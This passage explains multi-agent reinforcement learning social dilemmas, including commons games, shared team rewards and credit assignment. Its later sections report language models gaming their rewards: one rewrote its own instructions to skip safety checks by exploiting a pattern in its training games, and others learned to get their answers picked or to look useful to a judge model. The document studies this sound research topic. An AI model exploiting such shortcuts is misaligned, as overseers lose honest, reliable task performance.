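The first row of the table shows that more patient agents defected more, although people often associate patience with cooperation. Patience did help cooperation in the shared environments that degrade after a defection, because the penalty for defecting came later, but in Gathering the reward for defecting comes later. An apple collected 25 steps after a successful shot counts for 78% of an immediate one at a discount factor of 0.99 and only 7% at 0.9, so a short-sighted agent has little reason to spend time aiming. Leibo and colleagues offer this kind of explanation only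 for Gathering and do not explain the same effect in Wolfpack.

The store of experience held either 100,000 or one million past steps. The researchers suggest that extra experience of the other agent helps with dodging more than with aiming in Gathering, and helps wolves learn to coordinate in Wolfpack.

### "Highly aggressive" AI

Press coverage of the network-size result focused mostly on Gathering. Quartz's *Google’s AI got “highly aggressive” when competition got stressful* opened with the idea that a more intelligent network attacks more readily when attacking is rewarded, and mentioned the opposite result from Wolfpack only further down. ScienceAlert wrote that the system turns to aggression when it "feels like it's about to lose".

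An agent in Gathering receives 1 per apple, whatever its rival collects. The game has no prize for finishing ahead, so an agent can't be about to lose. Calling an agent "more intelligent" because its network has more hidden units is an overstatement. The study's own evidence also contradicts the general claim that smarter agents are more aggressive. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's summary for the public, that a greater capacity for complex strategies may produce either more or less cooperation, depending on the situation.

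A more serious limitation got less attention. TechCentral's *When our robot overlords arrive, will they decide to kill us* reports that Leibo told reporters the agents had no short-term memory and so could not infer each other's intent. The conflict in Gathering is therefore poor evidence of how agents that can remember and reciprocate would behave.

### A commons that agents ruin and then restore

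Apples in Gathering always grow back. Later in 2017, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues studied a larger game in which apples may not grow back, in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. A common-pool resource, such as a fishery or a pasture, is one that many can use and that each user depletes a little for everyone else. In their game, an empty spot regrows its apple with a probability of 0.1 per step if more than four apples remain nearby, 0.01 if only one or two remain, and zero if none do, so a stripped patch stays bare until the episode ends. Agents again earn 1 per apple and carry a beam, and one hit removes a rival for 25 steps.

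A total of apples says little about how a group got there, so the study introduced four measures that later work still uses. Efficiency is the group's total reward per step. Equality is based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. With $N$ agents whose episode totals are $R_i$, it is

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |R_i - R_j|}{2N \sum_i R_i}$$

Equality is 1 if all agents collect the same amount and $1/N$ if one of the $N$ agents collects everything. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples, so it falls when they exhaust the supply early. Peace is the average number of agents in play rather than temporarily removed.

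A single agent learned to harvest sustainably, but groups went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues name naïvety, tragedy and maturity. For about the first 900 episodes, agents wandered, picked the apples they found, and learned not to use the beam because it gained them nothing. Apples stayed plentiful. Then the agents became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the worst point, they collected fewer than half as many apples as they had when they moved at random.

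From about episode 1,500, the group recovered. Apples were now so scarce that agents benefited from removing rivals, and they learned to do so with the beam, first when apples were nearly gone and later when they were relatively plentiful. Peace declined steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose slightly above their original levels. Because some agents were always out of play, fewer were harvesting at once, and the apples had time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable policies.

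The results of the commons game complicate what Gathering seemed to show about early training. Beam use first fell and then rose, because the agents' learning changed how scarce apples were. Anyone who judged the group at episode 800 would have predicted lasting peace. The results also complicate what counts as defection, since a researcher who counted shots, as in Gathering, would have recorded the recovery as a breakdown of cooperation.

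The study described the incentives in larger groups with a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, instead of the two-by-two table. It plots the average return of each kind of agent against the number of others that choose one of the two strategies. After 3,000 episodes, an agent did better by using the beam whatever the others did, so in equilibrium all of them used it. The group would have collected the most if seven agents had not used it, so its recovery fell short of the best possible result.

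Perolat and colleagues also gave the beam to just one agent out of twelve. That agent learned to guard a territory and harvest it sustainably, while the other eleven generally depleted the rest of the map. When all agents had beams but walls divided the map into regions with single entrances, inequality rose, because the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the reward for a long time. This advantage eventually faded when the regions were equally rich, but when one region was richer, the other agents never caught up. This result is closer to early lock-in than anything reported for Gathering, though it concerns which agent wins rather than whether the group cooperates.

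### Later tests

The recovery seems to depend on the learning algorithm. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) reproduced the decline and recovery with deep Q-networks, but agents trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method, stayed in the greedy phase even with prolonged training. Differences in exploration may partly explain this. The agents in the 2017 study always took some random actions, including shots, while a policy-gradient agent can almost stop trying an action that seemed useless earlier in training.

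*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides nine such games that run on graphics processors. Agents can play a billion steps of the simplest game, 25 times the training length of the original Gathering runs, in under three hours. One game, Harvest: Open, is based directly on the commons game. PPO agents with individual rewards left an average of 0.9 apples on its map and earned a mean return of 67, while agents trained on a shared reward left about 24 apples and earned 420. The selfish agents' failure fits the earlier PPO result, though apples also grow back more slowly in this version than in the 2017 game, which makes recovery harder.

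Guo and colleagues also changed how to select the policies for comparison. They trained cooperators on a shared reward and defectors on individual rewards, all in the same environment, so the cooperators no longer came from an easier one. Their Schelling diagrams for the harvest games show fear: an agent does best by cooperating if all the others do, but not if some of them defect. In Harvest: Open, a single defector is enough to do severe damage by taking the last apple in a patch. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if agents keep a river clean, the diagram shows greed. At least three agents must clean before any apples grow, and once three are cleaning, another agent gains by leaving the work to them.

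The measured incentives do not always match the design. In Coop Mining, agents can dig iron alone for 1 point or dig gold together for 8 points each, and Guo and colleagues class it as a Stag Hunt. A Stag Hunt gives agents no reason to defect out of greed, but greed is the main incentive in their diagram of the game. Agents that had learned to cooperate neglected the iron, which left more of it for a defector. This would have been hard to predict from the point values, which is a good reason to estimate payoffs from trained agents, as Leibo and colleagues did.

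Gathering is now also used to test language models. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had models write a program to control ten players and revise it after seeing the results. When the feedback included measures such as equality and peace, the programs divided the map into territories and didn't attack. When the feedback was only the average reward, the programs contained elaborate combat routines, although total reward was nearly the same. The models had ready-made functions for finding paths and aiming the beam, which largely removed the difficulty of aiming that seems to have held back the small networks of 2017. However, as Gallego notes in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), using a single program to control every player turns the dilemma into a coordination problem, because no player has a separate interest.

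## Training every agent on one shared reward

Separate learners that all receive the same reward face no dilemma, just as a single program controlling every player faces none. An agent can raise its own reward only by raising everyone's. If the owner of the charging robots scores each of them on the group's total, no robot gains by staying plugged in.

Agents that share a reward can still fail to coordinate. In the Stag Hunt where a lone stag hunter loses 9 points, the threshold on individual rewards is 10/11. If each hunter instead receives the sum of both rewards, the totals are 8 for two stag hunters, −6 for a mixed pair and 2 for two hare hunters, and the threshold falls to 4/11. A pair that starts by choosing at random will then tend to learn to hunt the stag. But if both hunters have already settled on hares, the first one to switch lowers the shared reward from 2 to −6, so they can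 still get stuck on hares.

The agents also face a credit assignment problem. Du and colleagues point out that if one agent does something useful while another gets in the way, the agents cannot tell from the shared reward alone which of them earned it.

### Sharing the product or sharing the costs too

People use "team reward" for two schemes with different incentives. Suppose each of four agents can make a contribution that adds 3 to the group's total reward but carries an effort penalty of 1. In one scheme, the agents split the reward equally, but each takes its own penalty. In the other, they split the penalties equally too.

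| | Product shared, costs private | Product and costs shared |
|---|---|---|
| Change in an agent's reward if it contributes | 3/4 − 1 = −0.25 | (3 − 1)/4 = +0.5 |
| Reward of each agent if all four contribute | 2 | 2 |
| Reward of an agent that holds back while the other three contribute | 2.25 | 1.5 |

With private costs, every agent does better by not contributing, but if none of the four contributes, they all get nothing. Benefiting from others' contributions without contributing is called free-riding. The incentive to free-ride gets stronger as the group grows, because a contributor's share of what it produces is $3/N$ while its cost stays at 1. With shared costs, contributing raises the contributor's reward in a group of any size.

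The economist Bengt Holmström analysed the first scheme in 1982 under the name "moral hazard in teams". Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applies the analysis to AI agents. Let $\Delta Y$ be what an agent's effort adds to the group's product, $\alpha_i$ the share of the product that the agent receives, and $c_i$ its private cost. Effort is worthwhile for the group but not for the agent when

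$$\alpha_i\,\Delta Y < c_i < \Delta Y$$

In the example, $0.75 < 1 < 3$. Holmström's main result is that if effort is hidden and the shares must add up to the whole product, generally no way of dividing the product leads to the efficient amount of effort.

The result applies to a firm that splits its revenue among its staff. It need not apply to an owner training four robots, because the robots' rewards don't have to add up to a fixed total. The owner could credit every robot with the full 3, so that a robot gains 3 − 1 = 2 by contributing, even with private costs. The owner could also average the costs across the robots, if they are measurable. Both remedies require a single owner who sets every agent's reward.

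### Why larger groups learn more slowly

Suppose the four agents share all rewards and have no reason to free-ride. They still have to learn by trial and error that contributing is worthwhile, and this takes longer in a larger group.

Let each of $N$ agents contribute at random in half the rounds. Every contribution adds 2 to the group's total, after costs, and every agent receives the total as its reward. An agent's own choice therefore changes its reward by 2. The choices of the other $N-1$ agents also change it, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N-1}$, so in a single round

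$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{N-1}}$$

An agent can average out the noise by comparing rounds when it contributed with rounds when it did not. After $n$ rounds, the standard error of this comparison is $2\sqrt{(N-1)/n}$. The agent needs $n = 4(N-1)$ rounds for the effect of 2 to be twice the standard error, which is 12 rounds in a group of four and 396 in a group of a hundred. Giving each agent the average reward instead of the total makes no difference, because it divides both the signal and the noise by $N$.

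*Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) gives the corresponding approximation for policy-gradient methods:

$$\text{variance} \approx \sigma^2_{\text{self}} + (N-1)\,\sigma^2_{\text{others}}$$

The first term comes from the agent's own exploration and the second from the other agents' exploration. To keep the error constant, the amount of experience used for each update must grow in proportion to the number of agents.

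The problem is worse when a reward depends on everyone acting together. If a team is rewarded only when all its agents cooperate, and each untrained agent cooperates half the time, four agents succeed on average once in 16 rounds and ten succeed once in 1,024. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) analyses a simple cooperative game with two actions per agent, in which the chance that an update goes in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents.

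Sharing a reward can make a group do worse when even one teammate behaves erratically. In *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2018) put three learning agents and one that moved at random into a nine-cell world with rewards to collect. The group did worse when every agent received the average reward than when each kept its own. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of judging an action by a reward that also depends on everyone else's movements. Without the random agent, and with far more training, averaging gave slightly better results than competing.

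### Lazy agents

Some agents trained on a shared reward stop contributing. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call this the "lazy agent" problem and illustrate it with a two-player football team whose reward is the number of goals. If one player has learned to score with half its shots and the other scores with only one in ten, the team scores 0.4 fewer goals on average each time the weaker player shoots instead of its partner. The weaker player therefore learns not to shoot, and without practice it never improves.

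A lazy agent differs from a free-rider, which gets more by holding back than by contributing, so that the remedy is to change its reward. The weaker footballer receives the same reward as its partner, and both would receive more if it had learned to play. The problem is the poor policy it learned through trial and error, rather than its reward.

Sunehag and colleagues saw this happen when they trained one network to control two agents in a maze. The network learned to use one agent and leave the other idle. When each agent learned separately, it saw only a small area around itself, so it often received rewards for things its teammate had done out of sight and reinforced whatever it happened to be doing at the time. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes lazy agents as a persistent problem in teams of language models too.

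### Three older remedies

From about 2000 to 2020, researchers put a lot of work into extracting each agent's own effect from the shared reward.

**Difference rewards.** An agent receives the group's result minus what the result would have been if it had taken some default action $c_i$, such as doing nothing:

$$D_i = G(a) - G(a_{-i}, c_i)$$

Here $G$ is the group's result, $a$ is the list of everyone's actions and $a_{-i}$ is that list without agent $i$'s. In the example above, $D_i$ is 2 when the agent contributes and 0 when it does not, whatever the others do, so all the noise disappears. The agent's own action does not affect the second term, so any action that raises $D_i$ raises $G$ by the same amount, and the agent's aim still matches the group's. A toll equal to the delay a driver causes others applies the same subtraction to traffic. The difficulty is finding out what would have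 happened otherwise, which Sunehag and colleagues note can require knowledge of the whole system that nobody has.

**Counterfactual baselines.** Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients (COMA), published in 2018, replaces the default action with the agent's own average behaviour. A network learns to estimate the value $Q(s,a)$ of every combination of actions. The training signal is then

$$A_i = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid s)\, Q\big(s, (a_i', a_{-i})\big)$$

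where $\pi_i(a_i' \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent would have chosen $a_i'$. For an agent that contributes half the time, the signal is +1 after contributing and −1 after holding back. This avoids rerunning the environment, but the signal is only as good as the network's estimates.

**Value decomposition.** Sunehag and colleagues instead train a network for each agent so that their estimates add up to the value of the joint action:

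$$Q(a_1, \dots, a_N) \approx \sum_i Q_i(a_i)$$

Each estimate also depends on what that agent has observed. Training uses only the shared reward, and afterwards each agent can act without the others by choosing the action with its own highest estimate. The sum works for the charging robots. Estimates of 3 for a short charge and 1 for staying plugged in give the correct totals of 6, 4 and 2. No such pair of numbers fits the Stag Hunt with totals of 8, −6 and 2, because the value of one hunter's choice depends on the other's. A later method, QMIX, lets a network combine the estimates in more complicated ways, provided that raising any agent's estimate never lowers the total. QMIX still can't represent this Stag Hunt, because the better action changes with the partner's choice. In two-player maze tasks, value decomposition clearly beat both independent learners and a single network controlling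 both agents.

### Why plain shared rewards often do as well

These remedies proved less necessary than they seemed. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies, from 2020 and 2022, in which agents trained with PPO on the team reward alone matched the specialised methods on the StarCraft benchmarks, where each agent controls one unit in a battle.

One likely reason is that the agents in the PPO work shared one set of network weights. When one agent learns something useful, they all do, so a weaker player cannot fall behind as the footballer did. Sunehag and colleagues recommended sharing weights for this reason, to avoid lazy agents. The results are therefore weaker evidence about teams whose agents have separate networks.

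There is also a mathematical reason, which Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, set out. Let $\Psi_i$ be the direction in which to adjust agent $i$'s parameters to make its latest output more likely, so that a policy-gradient update is proportional to $\Psi_i$ times the reward $G$. If $B_i$ is any baseline that does not depend on the agent's own output, then on average

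$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi_i\,(G - B_i)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\Psi_i\, G\big]$$

Subtracting the baseline does not change the average direction of learning, which already improves the group's result. Giving each agent separate credit in this way can therefore help only by reducing noise. With enough data, an agent trained on the plain shared reward will move in the same direction.

Credit that ignores this condition can do harm. Ben-Gal and Tong consider a router that sends the user one of two language models' answers. It picks the first model's answer 80% of the time. If only the model whose answer is picked gets a reward, the first model receives 0.8 on average when both answers are correct, although the user would have got a correct answer without it. The model learns to get its answers picked, even when the other model's answer is better.

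### Avalon-M1: nine agents and one reward

Zarov and colleagues at General Reasoning tested the plain method on a much larger scale. Copies of their 120-billion-parameter model, Avalon-M1-Mini, work together as an organisation. One copy acts as chief executive, receives the task and hires up to eight specialists, giving each a role such as "Data Engineer". The agents use the same weights and differ only in their instructions and what they have read. They share files and a message board, and can read each other's work.

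Training covered 147 environments, including software projects, financial simulations and research tasks, and went as follows:

1. Sixteen organisations attempt the same task, with a time limit that rose during training from two hours to just over five.
2. Each organisation's reward is the total of everything its agents earned, $R = \sum_k \sum_t r_{k,t}$, where $k$ runs over the agents and $t$ over the tokens (pieces of text) they produced.
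3. The method compares this total with those of the other organisations in the group.
4. Every token that any agent in the organisation wrote becomes more likely if the total was above average and less likely if it was below, with the same strength for all agents.

This procedure does not estimate how much each agent contributed. A specialist that did nothing in a successful organisation receives the same reinforcement as the one that solved the task, and only comparison over many attempts can correct this. Agents also face no individual penalty for effort. Effort mainly uses up time, which runs out for all agents at once, so the reward gives free-riders no advantage.

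After 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training had risen from 46.3% to 51.8%. An organisation with a budget of eight hires beat a single copy of the trained model on 12 of the 16, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 points higher. The score rose from 23.8% to 39.0% on a set of olympiad-level proofs, but fell from 48.3% to 41.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding benchmark. Much of the organisations' advantage came from doing more work. On the benchmarks where they beat the single agent, a single agent required to write as much text as the whole organisation recovered about four fifths of the gain, but took about three times as long.

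The organisations also changed how they worked. Specialists planned or offered to help a teammate in nearly 60% of organisations, up from 10%, and agents reviewed each other's work in 67%, up from 40%. In software projects, chief executives increasingly hired a lead engineer to write most of the code while others tested it. The reward did not specify any of these roles, though the designers imposed the role of chief executive and penalised organisations that hired fewer agents than their budget allowed. The agents' helpfulness at work did not carry over reliably to other games the researchers tried.

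Zarov and colleagues conclude that a flat collective reward is enough to train useful organisations. Their evidence supports this, but it doesn't show that a flat reward is the best choice, because they did not train a version with separate credit for comparison. They needed large batches, which grew from 200 to 900 groups of attempts per update, and they doubt that the method alone would work for hundreds of agents. This is what one would expect from the variance formula.

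### When helping costs the helper

Malenfant's experiment is much smaller and looks at a single act that requires an agent to give up reward. Two agents each choose from their own list of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. An agent can't find out which of its own options is unsafe, but it can give up 0.10 to find out which of its partner's is. Doing so also means losing the chance to earn 0.35 by answering an easy question. It can then post a warning, which the partner can use to choose safely. Each correct final choice earns 0.15 for the agent that makes it, and if both choose correctly, each earns another 0.50.

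Suppose a query in the same game costs 0.20, and agents pass on and follow every warning. If both agents query, each earns 0.45. With private costs, an agent that answers the easy question while its partner queries earns 0.50, so it free-rides. If both agents instead receive the average of their two payoffs, the same choice lowers its reward from 0.45 to 0.15, so it does better by querying. At the standard cost of 0.10, querying is the better reply under both schemes if the partner queries. But when the agent is unsure what its partner will do, querying has the higher expected reward only if the partner queries with a probability above 0.90 with private costs, or above 0.30 with averaged payoffs.

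Malenfant first tested whether language models respond to such incentives without further training. Malenfant gave the models the payoffs, including their own share of the value of team success, and paired them with a scripted partner that always cooperated. With this partner, querying should benefit an agent if its share exceeds 0.35 plus the query cost. Three models started querying close to this threshold, with average errors between 0.013 and 0.030. Nemotron-3 Ultra queried in none of 405 decisions just below the threshold and in 404 of 405 just above it.

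Other models did not free-ride when doing so would have raised their payoff. Fable 5 queried in 98% of the decisions where querying lowered its payoff, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In some of its explanations, it acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping its partner safe. Holmström's inequality therefore predicts what a model that maximises its stated payoff will do, but a language model may have learned other priorities before it plays the game.

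In the second experiment, models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions to raise the team's score, which averaged both agents' rewards and costs. One of them, Muse Spark 1.1, went from succeeding in 22% of games to succeeding in all of them, while going from asking at 51% of opportunities to asking at 0.3%. In the training games, the most attractive option was always the unsafe one, and the model had learned to pick the second most attractive without asking. When Malenfant removed this pattern, the model succeeded in 12.5% of games, compared with 89% under its original instructions. When the least attractive option was the unsafe one, it succeeded in none, compared with 100% under its original instructions.

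Skipping the query was the best policy for the team as long as the pattern held, so it was not free-riding. Two agents that guess correctly and also answer their easy questions score 1.00 each, while two that query and warn each other score 0.55, so a perfectly shared reward reinforced skipping the query.

Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, gives separate credit for useful queries. It replays each game with and without the query, in several versions that look identical to the agents but have different unsafe options. A query earns credit only if it improves the result in every version. With the resulting instructions, Muse queried every time and succeeded in every game, whether or not the pattern held. In games with the original pattern, the success rate of a much smaller model, OLMo-7B, rose from 3% under the score-only method to 42%. But CREDIT also changes the training games. The shortcut stops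 working once identical-looking games have different answers, and this alone might have preserved much of the querying. Malenfant also used these scores to optimise only the instructions, whereas Zarov and colleagues changed the model's weights.

### Whether agents need separate credit

Both studies found that a collective score can greatly improve a team's results without any estimate of who contributed what. They differ on whether better team results are sufficient. Zarov and colleagues judge their method by the organisation's results and how it divides its work. Malenfant also measures whether each agent obtained the information, passed it on and used it, and finds that a team can achieve a perfect result even after all three behaviours have disappeared. Avalon-M1 improved on unfamiliar benchmarks, so a shortcut as narrow as Muse's is unlikely to explain those gains, but they don't show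 which specialists were useful.

Unlike those two studies, Ben-Gal and Tong trained the same agents on the same task with and without separate credit. They used small language models that answered school mathematics problems and a router that chose among their answers. With three agents, they found no clear difference between the shared reward and separate credit. With nine, agents that received credit for the difference their presence made learned faster and could be trained at twice the learning rate. This fits the calculation that noise from teammates grows with the size of the group, though nine agents competing to answer one question differ from nine colleagues working on a software project.

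Results for smaller teams are mixed. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) trained pairs in which one model thinks about a problem and the other solves it. It credited each model with the difference between the pair's result and the result without that model. The pairs often got better at mathematics, but the gains varied between models and datasets.

Calculating separate credit for each agent can also be difficult. The Shapley value, a standard measure from game theory, averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. Calculating it exactly means evaluating every possible group of agents. Nine agents can form 512 groups, counting the empty one, and twenty can form more than a million. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) considers the method unworkable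 for teams of industrial size, even with sampling. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes an alternative that takes less computation, in which another language model reads the whole conversation and judges what each agent contributed. The quality of the credit then depends on that model's judgement, and an agent could learn to appear useful to it without helping the team.

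## How much weight on others' rewards is enough

A fully shared reward leaves an agent with no reason to defect, but it also fills the agent's reward with the effects of everyone else's behaviour. A designer can settle for something in between and let the agent's own outcome count for more than its partner's. For two agents, the training reward is then

$$u_i = (1-w)\,r_i + w\,r_j$$

where $r_i$ is the agent's own outcome, $r_j$ is its partner's, and $w$ is the sharing weight. At $w = 0$ the reward is individual, and at $w = 1/2$ both agents receive the average of the two outcomes. Above 1/2, an agent's partner counts for more than the agent itself.

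### Thresholds in the small games

Suppose the owner of the charging robots trains them on this mixture. A robot whose partner keeps its charges short scores 3 by doing the same and $4(1-w)$ by staying plugged in. A robot whose partner stays plugged in scores $4w$ with a short charge and 1 by staying plugged in too. A short charge is better in the first case if $3 > 4(1-w)$ and in the second if $4w > 1$. Both conditions reduce to $w > 1/4$.

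For learners without memory, the bracket that sets the direction of learning becomes $4w - 1$, whatever the partner does. At $w = 0.2$ it is −0.2 instead of −1, so cooperation still declines, but five times more slowly. Someone who stopped training early could mistake the slow decline for success. Exploration makes the change at the threshold, $w = 0.25$, less abrupt. With the exploration bonus at $\eta = 0.25$, the robots settle at 31% cooperation for $w = 0.2$ and 69% for $w = 0.3$, compared with less than 2% for $w = 0$.

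The same calculation works for any two-player dilemma. Sharing leaves $R$ and $P$ alone, because both agents get the same in those outcomes, and brings the other two payoffs closer together:

$$T' = (1-w)\,T + wS, \qquad S' = (1-w)\,S + wT$$

Greed disappears when $w$ exceeds $(T-R)/(T-S)$, and fear disappears when $w$ exceeds $(P-S)/(T-S)$. For the charging robots, both thresholds are 1/4. Chicken has only greed, and its threshold is 1/3.

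The Stag Hunt has only fear, and there a small weight can already help. Hunting stag is better for an agent if its partner does so with a probability above

$$q^* = \frac{1-3w}{2}$$

Hunting stag gives a hunter more reward than hunting hare when the probability that its partner hunts stag is above a threshold. With weight $w$ on the partner's reward, this threshold is 1/2 at $w = 0$, 0.35 at $w = 0.1$, and zero at $w = 1/3$. Two untrained hunters who choose at random start exactly at the threshold when $w = 0$ and above it when $w = 0.1$. Two hunters who have already settled on hares need a weight above 1/3 before switching to stag raises either one's reward.

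In the version where a lone stag hunter loses 9 points, the required probability is $(10-12w)/11$, which reaches zero only at $w = 5/6$. Hunting stag beside a committed hare hunter lowers the pair's total from 2 to −6, so an agent would do so only if it weighted its partner's reward at least five times as heavily as its own.

All these thresholds assume that both agents' rewards use the same unit. If robot B's owner scored 10 points per parcel and robot A's owner scored 1, A would keep its charges short for any $w$ above 1/31, but B would do so only for $w$ above 10/13. With $w = 1/2$ on both sides, A would cooperate and B would stay plugged in. Parcel scores are easy to convert to a common unit, but it's harder to see how to weigh one passenger's comfort against another's lost time.

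### The selfishness level and the self-interest level

Game theorists have used such thresholds to measure how hard it is to cooperate in a game. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) adds a multiple $\lambda$ of the group's total payoff to each player's payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest $\lambda$ at which some outcome with the highest total is a Nash equilibrium in which no player chooses randomly. For the charging robots, cooperating against a cooperator brings $3 + 6\lambda$ and defecting brings $4 + 4\lambda$. These are equal at $\lambda = 1/2$, which is the selfishness level. With two players, $\lambda$ corresponds to a sharing weight of $\lambda/(1+2\lambda)$, which is again 1/4.

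*The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) shows that in two-player dilemmas with $S = 0$, the selfishness level is $(T-R)/(2R-T)$ if there is greed and zero if there is not. The Stag Hunt therefore has a level of zero, although many pairs of learners end up hunting hares. The measure concerns only whether mutual cooperation can last once agents have reached it.

Fear can also remain after greed is gone. Roesch and colleagues prove that a Prisoner's Dilemma with $P > T - R$ turns into a Stag Hunt at its selfishness level. Suppose each robot delivers 2 parcels instead of 1 when both stay plugged in. Greed still ends at $w = 1/4$, but fear lasts until $w = 1/2$. At $w = 0.3$, a robot does better by cooperating only if its partner cooperates more than 80% of the time, so a pair that began by choosing at random would still learn to defect.

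In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) use a stricter test, which requires cooperation to be the better choice whatever the others do. Their self-interest level is the largest share $s$ of its own reward that each agent can keep while cooperation still passes this test. With two agents, $s = 1 - w$, so the level is 3/4 for the charging robots and 2/3 for the Stag Hunt. This is the more useful number for a designer who doesn't know where learning will start.

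In larger groups, each agent keeps a weight of $s$ on its own reward and spreads the rest evenly over the others' rewards. Whether a larger group needs more sharing depends on who benefits from a cooperative act. If cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises every other member's by 3, the agent can keep up to 3/4 and still have no incentive to defect, whatever the group's size. In a public goods game that doubles each contribution and divides it equally among all $n$ members, an agent must keep less than $2/n$, which is half in a group of four and a tenth in a group of twenty.

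Some games have an infinite selfishness level. One of Apt and Schäfer's examples is Cournot competition, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. At the output with the highest joint profit, a firm that produces slightly more raises its own profit and barely reduces the joint profit, so a firm that gives its own profit any extra weight has an incentive to expand. The incentive shrinks as $\lambda$ grows, so the firms can get close to the optimum without reaching it. This optimum doesn't take customers' interests into account.

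### Estimates from trained agents

These calculations need a payoff table, which a game with thousands of steps does not have. Roesch and colleagues suggest finding the states in which one agent could exploit the other and taking the highest selfishness level among them. This was too complex for their experiments with Cleanup and Harvest, so they set $\lambda$ by hand and found that 100 gave noticeably better group results. At that value, an agent's own reward counts only 1% more than each other agent's, so the experiment gives little evidence about how small a weight would be enough.

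Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, looked for the threshold itself. They used three games from Melting Pot, a DeepMind collection of multi-agent test environments, and trained each agent on

$$R_i' = s\,R_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

They made the test deliberately hard by starting from agents with selfish habits:

1. A single agent learned the game alone, and the researchers then added players one at a time, each with an individual reward.
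2. They lowered $s$ in steps, from a ratio of 20 to 1 between an agent's own reward and each other agent's down to 1 to 1. The agents trained for 18 million environment steps at each value.
3. They compared the group's total reward across the values and took the largest $s$ whose result was not statistically worse than the best.

If agents abandon selfish habits at some value of $s$, cooperation is probably the only behavior that learning can settle on at that value. Five training runs per game support this inference but don't prove it.

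| Environment | Share an agent can keep | Own reward relative to each other agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest, 7 agents | 0.29 to 0.33 | 2.5 to 3 times |
| Clean Up, 7 agents | 0.25 to 0.29 | 2 to 2.5 times |
| Externality Mushrooms, 5 agents | Not a social dilemma | – |

If the seven agents split all rewards equally, each would keep 0.14 of its own reward. Both dilemmas therefore need a lot of sharing, though less than an equal split.

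In Commons Harvest, a version of the earlier commons game, the group's average total rose abruptly from 295 apples at $s = 0.33$ to 540 at $s = 0.29$. Clean Up changes more gradually, and its estimate depends on the statistical cut-off. Its total at $s = 0.29$ was lower than its best total, with a p-value of 0.06. Willis and colleagues counted this as worse because they used a cut-off of 0.1. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, the estimate for Clean Up would be the same as for Commons Harvest.

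Agents that had only played alone, and so had no selfish habits, needed slightly less sharing. When the researchers put them straight into a full group, they learned to cooperate even when they kept slightly more of their own reward than the estimated level, though they learned more slowly. In both dilemmas, the group did best at the estimated level rather than with a team reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that a larger stake in its own results helps an agent tell which of its actions worked.

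Sharing rewards did not improve the total in Externality Mushrooms, although the game's immediate payoffs look like a dilemma. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 points divided among all five agents, so the eater gets only 0.4. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later when others eat the new ones. Even a selfish agent therefore does better by eating green mushrooms. Agents that started in the full group didn't learn this because the benefit arrives so much later, and changing the sharing weight could not fix that.

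### From competition to cooperation in Pong

An earlier experiment directly varied the reward for scoring in the video game Pong, where two players hit a ball back and forth. Normally, the player who scores gets +1 and the player who misses gets −1. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) kept the penalty for missing at −1 and trained pairs of independent deep Q-networks with nine different rewards for scoring, from +1 to −1. When the reward for scoring is −1, both players lose a point whenever the ball goes out.

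Moving through the lower half of this range is equivalent to varying the sharing weight $w$. If the player who misses the ball gets −1 and the other player gets 0, mixing the rewards gives them $-(1-w)$ and $-w$. Dividing both by $1-w$ returns the first reward to −1 and makes the other player's reward $-w/(1-w)$.

| Reward for scoring | Equivalent $w$ | Hits per point | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
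| +1 | – | 7.2 | 114 |
| +0.5 | – | 6.9 | 148 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.3 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 0.20 | 5.2 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 6.2 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 0.43 | 410 | 592 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 655 | 393 |

Rallies stayed short until $w$ reached a value between $0.33$ and $0.43$, and then became about 65 times longer. In some of them, both players moved to the top edge and passed the ball straight across indefinitely. Because this happened in only some rallies, rally length varied enormously in the two settings with the longest average rallies. Tampuu and colleagues add that a learning algorithm with more accurate value estimates might have cooperated at higher rewards for scoring, so the threshold depends partly on the algorithm.

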